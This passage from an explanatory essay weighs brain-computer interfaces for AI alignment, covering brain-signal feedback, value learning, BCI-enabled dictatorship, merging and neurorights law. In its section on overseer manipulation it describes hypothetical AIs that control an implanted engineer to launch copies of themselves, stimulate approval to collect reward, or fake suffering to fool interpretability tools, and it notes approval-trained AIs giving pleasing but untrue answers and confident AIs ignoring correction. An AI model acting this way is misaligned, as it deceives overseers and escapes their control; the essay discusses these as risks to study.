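where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that a person would see the action as a mistake, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. Without the brain signal, the arm succeeded 22% of the time. With α at 0.3 it succeeded 37% of the time, but at 0.5 only 14%, probably because the noise in the signal began to outweigh the task reward.

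The size of the gain is uncertain because results varied widely. The task reward covered only success and collisions, so almost any further hint might have helped. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the brain signal with human ratings or a simple programmed hint, such as the distance to the object. The recordings came from an older public dataset, in which the twelve people watched a different robot from the arm their reactions were used to train.

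Other researchers train speech and language models to match brain activity. In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025), researchers record people's fMRI responses to speech, then adjust a speech model until it can predict those responses from the same audio. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) extends this method to several people at once. In *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), tuning on fMRI also helped models predict recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, so the models had learned more than patterns specific to fMRI.

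Mineault and colleagues report that an earlier study improved three families of speech model in this way, and that the gains included better speech recognition. Such gains make a model more capable without giving it better goals. None of this work tests whether brain recordings teach a model about human values better than text does.

In *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, Short, Basart and Erisken (2026) used EEG from people reading to change, without any training, how much weight a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave to different words. The model's scores on reading-comprehension tasks rose by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Control tests with shuffled EEG indicated that the gain depended on matching the signals to the right words. The study didn't show that EEG is a better guide than something cheaper, such as eye tracking.

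Brain scans didn't help in the most direct test of using them to teach AI values. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024, *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*) used fMRI scans of people who had read short scenarios and rated how moral the actions were. In 450 training runs, they trained four language models on text examples with moral labels, on the scans, or on both. The best model, RoBERTa-large, averaged 79.0% on the main test after training on text alone and 80.6% with the scans added. Another model, DeBERTa, fell from 64.1% to 52.9% when the scans were added. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Training on the scans also didn't significantly improve how closely the models' internal activity matched the brain's.

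This is only weak evidence against the idea. The models were tiny by current standards, and Mineault and colleagues suggest there may have been too little brain data. They recommend recording a few people for tens or even hundreds of hours each, perhaps while the participants play games that involve cooperation and moral choices. In 2024 they had "yet to see a clear demonstration" of fine-tuning on brain data that was directly relevant to AI safety, and the newer experiments don't provide one.

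### Do brain signals show what people value?

Brain recordings aren't labeled, so researchers who want to know which signals mean approval have to show people things, ask how they feel and match the answers to the recordings. A decoder trained this way learns any mistakes in the answers. It could still be useful, for instance when asking would interrupt someone or when they had a reason to lie. Training a model to imitate brain activity might avoid the need for these answers, since it could learn to predict raw signals without anyone knowing what they mean.

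Donoso acknowledges that the signals are noisy and differ from person to person, and that activity in a particular brain region doesn't reliably show what someone is thinking. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who approaches alignment through neuroscience, pointed out that brain signals might have an advantage over ratings because people react in several ways at once. Something might score 4 out of 10 for approval, 6 for embarrassment and 7 for humour. Nobody can keep track of fifteen such scores by introspection, but a BCI might read them together. Byrnes added that some of the relevant areas are hard to record because they lie deep in the brain, and he had no opinion on whether the extra scores would help with alignment. An fMRI scanner can measure activity in those areas, but the person has to lie still inside it.

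Value learning is also difficult because the brain may not contain a separate store of values for a device to read. Donoso cites evidence that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, tracks how much people value very different kinds of goods. But wanting a snack is very different from having a considered view about how society should treat animals. Mineault and colleagues describe the brain's rewards as a mixture of many drives that change with a person's condition and over their lifetime. For example, water is very rewarding to someone who is thirsty and much less so after they drink, so an AI that learned from only one of those moments would be wrong about what the person values.

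Another idea in the roadmap is to infer the brain's loss functions. In machine learning, a loss function is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and the brain may have something similar that shapes how it learns. If researchers could identify it, they could build the helpful parts into an AI and leave out drives such as aggression. They could look for it by comparing the brain with AI models trained for different goals, by working backwards from the dopamine neurons that signal unexpected rewards, or by inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

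So far these methods can't identify the brain's goals. A model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted the brain responses of people who spoke only English equally well, so a good match doesn't show which goal the brain has. Scores for how well vision models match the brain have hardly improved in six years, and the standard technique for inferring goals from behaviour works only on small problems. Researchers also have little data on how the brain builds complex rewards, such as money, out of basic ones, such as food, and they lack good tools for tracing how genes produce the circuits behind innate rewards.

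Even a perfect reading of someone's reaction wouldn't show whether they had understood the AI's work. Suppose an AI writes software with a security flaw that a reviewer misses. The BCI correctly detects that the reviewer is satisfied, and training rewards the flawed code. Error-related potentials have the same weakness, because they appear only when a person perceives an error. The problem grows as AI systems do more work that people can't easily check. Brain signals can't reveal a flaw that nobody suspects, but they might show that a reviewer was unsure about work they approved, since some of the studies Donoso cites link prefrontal activity to confidence. Someone could then check that work again.

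Human reactions might still be useful where developers would otherwise rely on feedback from another AI, which they increasingly use because it is cheap. In a comment on the 2023 workshop, one reader suggested that even a coarse signal of fear or disgust, gathered from many people, might be more trustworthy than AI feedback. Simple EEG or a smartwatch that measures how well the skin conducts electricity might be enough to test this.

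More data about people can also make an AI more dangerous. An AI rewarded for approval during training may learn to give answers that feel right whether or not they are true, and detailed recordings of people's reactions would make this easier. AE Studio warned that BCIs could give AI systems information that helps them manipulate people, including facts about human thinking that people don't know themselves.

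Some alignment proposals also depend on an AI being unsure what people want, because that gives it a reason to accept correction. If brain data made the AI confident that it could predict this, it would have less reason to listen when people objected. Legal limits on collecting brain data could reduce these risks, but they would leave less data for training AI.

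## Could linking brains to AI make matters worse?

BCIs could do harm even if they did nothing for alignment. An AI could tamper with a brain directly only through a device that can send signals into it, but a government could learn a good deal about its citizens from devices that only read brain activity. Some dangers would arise only if many people used BCIs, and several would exist even if every AI were aligned.

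### Could an AI manipulate the person overseeing it?

An AI can already try to manipulate its overseers through text. Write access to their brains would let it act on them directly, and niplav argues that people would be much worse at resisting this. Humans evolved among others who lied to them and flattered them, so they have some defences against persuasion in words, but they had no reason to evolve defences against interference with their neurons. Limiting the device to a few bits or one small brain region might not be enough, because the brain's regions are connected. Such limits would also make the device less useful. niplav imagines an AI, confined to a computer by its developers, that takes control of the person connected to it and has them start copies of it on more powerful machines.

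This danger requires an implant that can write to the brain, and a misaligned AI or a human attacker to exploit it. Even if few people have implants, one engineer with an implant and the right passwords could be enough. Many implants receive software updates wirelessly, and *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's website, warns of "brainjacking", in which an intruder takes over a brain stimulator.

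No existing device can steer someone's decisions with the precision niplav's scenario needs, but software already controls how some patients' brains are stimulated. In adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, an implant tracks a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second in a small structure deep in the brain and adjusts the current within about ten milliseconds. The MIT essay supports such devices but warns that if a controller keeps learning, its behaviour could drift from what its makers tested, and neither patient nor doctor could see why. Similar implants for depression act on circuits involved in mood. If a device were adjusting the mood of someone supervising an AI, that person might not notice that they had become less inclined to object.

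An AI would be especially risky if it could stimulate a person's brain and was rewarded whenever a decoder detected that person's approval. It could earn the reward by stimulating the feeling of approval, without improving its answers. This could happen even if the AI had no plan to escape or take over, as long as stimulation was the easier way to get the reward.

niplav accepts that read-only devices rule out a takeover through the neurons, though an AI could still use the recordings to learn about human psychology faster. It could also manipulate people through what they see. In niplav's example, a person uses software to inspect an AI's internal workings, and the AI changes those workings so that it appears to be suffering from a lack of freedom. The trick would work without a BCI, but a read-only BCI could show the AI whether it was succeeding.

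### Could BCIs make a dictatorship permanent?

Governments could misuse BCIs even without a misaligned AI. Rafferty (2021) argues that the technology could make totalitarian rule permanent. Opposition from within is one of the main threats to such regimes. Their police can watch what people do, but an official who has lost faith in the leader can hide it for years. Devices that read emotions and attitudes would expose that official before he spoke to anyone. Devices that can also alter brain activity could punish disloyal thoughts with pain, or leave people physically unable to feel anger at the state.

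Rafferty then considers what happens over centuries. Nuclear weapons already protect major powers from conquest. If BCIs also protected dictators from revolt, a dictatorship with both technologies might never fall. Democracies would still collapse occasionally, so the number of dictatorships would keep growing.

In the 2020 version, Rafferty estimated the chance of permanent global totalitarianism within a century by multiplying five probabilities. He put the chance that suitable BCIs come into wide use at 70%, that some government uses them to control its population at 30%, that this kind of rule spreads across the world at 5%, that it reaches practically everyone at 90%, and that it lasts indefinitely at 90%:

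0.7 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0085,

or a little under 1%. He meant these as cautious figures, and a less cautious set gave 5.4%. For comparison, he cited the economist Bryan Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance of lasting global totalitarianism over a thousand years, which is about 0.5% per century. All five inputs are guesses. Changing the chance of worldwide spread from 5% to 1% would reduce the result to 0.17%.

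The 70% figure is the easiest to dispute. Rafferty assumed that BCIs capable of reading and controlling minds would be easier to build than AI with general human-level ability. Critics replied that the AI would probably be easier, because experiments on living brains are slow and difficult, and progress in AI since then supports their view. Superintelligence would probably change how dictators keep or lose power far more than BCIs would, so a forecast that largely omits it is a poor guide to the later part of the century.

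The full scenario also requires cheap devices that can precisely read from and write to the brain, and that most people wear or have implanted. Regulators could restrict implants to patients. Decoders might work badly on unwilling people, since each brain represents complicated thoughts in its own way. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes an fMRI experiment in which a decoder reconstructed language that people heard or imagined, but participants could disrupt it by deliberately thinking about something else. A regime could punish people for this, but it still wouldn't know what they had been thinking.

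A dictator might not need to scan everyone, however. Keller, in *Don't Build Mindreading*, objects to Conduit, a company collecting data to develop what it calls telepathy. Keller accepts that the technology could help disabled people and create trust, but thinks it would help dictators most, because they have the most to gain from detecting disloyalty. Keller imagines generals and senior officials in 2030 putting on a headband for work and answering a short quiz about the leader's doctrines. This would need only read access and perhaps a few thousand users. It would also catch people like Oskar Schindler, who saved more than a thousand Jews from the Nazis by repeatedly lying to officials. Decker, in *No, We Should Not Develop Telepathy*, shares this fear but doubts that Conduit's method will work well, because both people's thoughts and the recordings are noisy.

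The same technology could also restrain the powerful. Heads of government could prove that they had no secret weapons programme or hidden AI project, which would make treaties easier to enforce. Soldiers could take verified oaths to defend a constitution. In a reply to *Don't Build Mindreading*, one reader doubted that rulers would submit to such tests, since they could plead state secrets or bring a device they had tuned themselves. *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* (2026) argues that whether lie detectors strengthen or restrain the powerful depends largely on how much a detector needs its subject to cooperate. A ruler can order his officers into a scanner, but the public usually can't force him into one.

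### Would BCIs speed up the wrong research?

If only the people who build AI adopted enhancement, they could build a misaligned AI sooner, so this danger doesn't depend on one already existing. Enhancement would probably need write access to the brain. In one scenario niplav describes, alignment researchers get the advantage because a company that cares about alignment gains a long lead and supplies its devices only to safety organisations. niplav's example is Neuralink, but Musk also sells a chatbot, so he seems very unlikely to give implants only to people who want to slow AI down. Discoveries about the brain could also help developers build more capable AI, since models of neurons partly inspired today's neural networks.

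Supporters of neurotechnology have a reply, which they call differential neurotechnology development. It means building the most beneficial or protective devices before the others. A 2022 proposal estimated that the world spends about $4 billion a year developing neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord, excluding drugs, and that almost nobody spends it with this aim. It suggested that donors pay for:

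- research and forecasts to find out which devices would reduce risk, for less than $100,000 in the near term
- a shared pool of patents, also for less than $100,000, so that one company could not block safer designs
- open-source software that the public could inspect
- new organisations to build protective devices, for tens of millions of dollars over about five years

Brain imaging for alignment is a natural candidate because it only reads from the brain and might need only a few volunteers. But according to the proposal, current technologies would need 10 to 20 years of concerted effort before they could meaningfully help AI safety. Counting from 2022, that is 2032 to 2042, well after many forecasters now expect very capable AI.

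It is also hard to decide which devices are protective. Read-only devices are the safest choice for guarding against an AI that manipulates its overseer, but they are also the devices Keller fears a dictator would use. Keller also argues that developing a technology for anyone speeds it up for everyone, because trained staff, datasets and suppliers spread from one company to the next. Funders can choose which device comes first, but they have much less say over who uses it later.

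### Would a merged person still be the same person?

The philosopher Susan Schneider has an objection to merging that would apply even if the AI were aligned and nobody abused it. In *Artificial You* (2019), she asks whether a person who begins a series of radical enhancements would still exist at the end. Many supporters of merging, including Ray Kurzweil, think that a person is a pattern of information processing, so the material that carries it doesn't matter. Schneider replies that radical enhancement changes the pattern too, so on their own theory it might end the person it was supposed to save. They would need to explain which changes a person can survive. The theory also has trouble with copies, because if a computer could run the same pattern while the original brain was still alive, there would be two candidates for being the same person.

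Schneider adds that nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness. If they can't, someone who replaced enough of their brain with chips might stop experiencing anything while still talking and behaving as before.

In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers argues that a person could survive the gradual replacement of their brain. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of the brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that any one operation ends the person, so after 100 months the same person should still be there. The argument is weaker when applied to merging with AI, because Chalmers's circuits do only what the old tissue did, whereas an enhancement is supposed to do more.

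Defenders of gradual change can reasonably reply that a child who becomes an adult changes far more than any existing implant could change anyone, yet almost everyone thinks the child survives. Each stage grows out of the one before and keeps many of its memories, habits and attachments. If this continuity is enough for survival, a slow merge could preserve a person too, even without a sharp line between safe and fatal changes.

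But this defence depends on the human part continuing to matter. If the added part outgrew the biological part as far as Kurzweil predicts, a person's memories might survive in the combined mind without noticeably influencing what it did. It would then be doubtful both that the person had survived and that a human was in control. This danger could affect even a single user, but it requires extensive replacement of the brain or a deep two-way connection to it, which is far more than an implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor.

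### What do neurorights protect?

Smaller changes to the sense of self already trouble some patients. In *Four Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI* (2017), the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his colleagues described a man who had used a brain stimulator for depression for seven years. He had begun to wonder whether the way he behaved towards people came from the device, his illness or himself.

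Yuste and colleagues wanted companies to keep neural data private by default, and governments to regulate its sale. They called for international protection of people's ability to choose their own actions (agency) and remain themselves (identity). They also wanted limits on augmentation, fair access to it, and safeguards against bias in the devices' algorithms. Proposals like these became known as neurorights, which are legal protections for brain data, mental privacy and freedom from mental manipulation.

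Chile went furthest, amending Article 19 of its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ruled for Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment. He had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and objected to the company keeping his recordings. Emotiv said it had anonymised the data and he had agreed to its terms. The court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device. The headset only read from the brain, so the court did not have to decide how the amendment applies to devices that write to it.

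American states have mostly extended their privacy laws. Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information their laws protect in 2024, and Connecticut and Montana passed their own measures in 2025. Colorado generally requires companies to get consent, but its definition covers biological data used to identify someone, so it may leave out data from a device that only tracks mood. California lets consumers limit some uses of their neural data, but not of conclusions a company draws about their minds from other data. The MIND Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how to protect neural data. These measures deal with what companies do with recordings and barely address brain stimulation.

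The broadest guidance comes from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, whose 194 member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. According to UNESCO, the recommendation covers not only brain data but also data such as eye movements and heart rate when someone uses them to infer mental states. It says governments should prevent the use of neurotechnology for social control or to enforce political conformity, keep its use at work strictly voluntary, and address closed-loop environments, which respond to a user's brain signals and may influence them in turn. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, it also says governments should ban the use of neural data for manipulation by recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online, and prohibit pressure on people to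 enhance themselves.

These provisions come close to addressing the problem of an AI acting through a BCI, but the recommendation is not legally binding, and it mainly concerns misuse by companies, employers and governments rather than an AI pursuing its own goals. Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO told UN News (2025) that "humans have to be in the loop". That rule is sensible for most machines but offers less protection when the machine can alter the judgement of the human in the loop.

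The European Union's AI Act is binding and comes closer to addressing this risk. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and its explanatory text mentions that interfaces between machines and brains could make this easier. The ban could therefore apply to an AI that manipulated someone through an implant. But it works by holding companies and users responsible, and fining them would do little to stop an AI that had already escaped their control.

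Technical limits might do more. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes restricting a learning controller to a range of voltages, frequencies and pulse widths that regulators have approved, and letting doctors restore any earlier version of its software. The device would also decode brain signals internally and send out only the resulting commands, so that an intruder on the wireless link couldn't collect the full recordings. Such limits would have to be built into hardware that the AI couldn't rewrite.

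### Are new rights necessary?

Some legal scholars think neurorights add little. In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), Jan Christoph Bublitz argues that proponents treat the brain as too special and haven't shown that new human rights are needed. He would rather develop existing ones, such as freedom of thought. Before UNESCO wrote its recommendation, its bioethics committee also asked whether existing rights were enough.

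The vagueness of neurorights is also a practical problem. A right to psychological continuity, for example, is meant to protect people from unwanted changes to their personality. But a successful treatment for severe depression may change how a patient thinks, feels and behaves, which is why they wanted it. A court would have to distinguish that patient from someone whose device had changed them against their will, and the patient's approval might not be enough to tell them apart if the device could have caused it. Existing rights have the same problem, so rejecting neurorights wouldn't solve it.

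Strict rules could also delay treatment for people who badly need it, including some who are fully conscious but unable to speak or move. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* estimates that about 3.5 million Americans have speech or movement disorders that require communication aids, and that most of them use tools that produce only 10 to 15 words a minute. One experimental speech implant reached 62 words a minute, although it got nearly a quarter of the words wrong.

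How much patients would lose depends on which rule a government chooses. The essay suggests that commercial devices should decode only the brain areas that control movement unless a patient gives informed consent for more. The best speech implants already record from these areas, so their users would lose little. Tight limits on sharing recordings might hurt them more, because developers hope to cut each new user's calibration time from hours to minutes by training decoders on data from many patients. Developers could train on each patient's recordings where they are stored and combine only the results, or an independent trustee could hold the data on patients' behalf.
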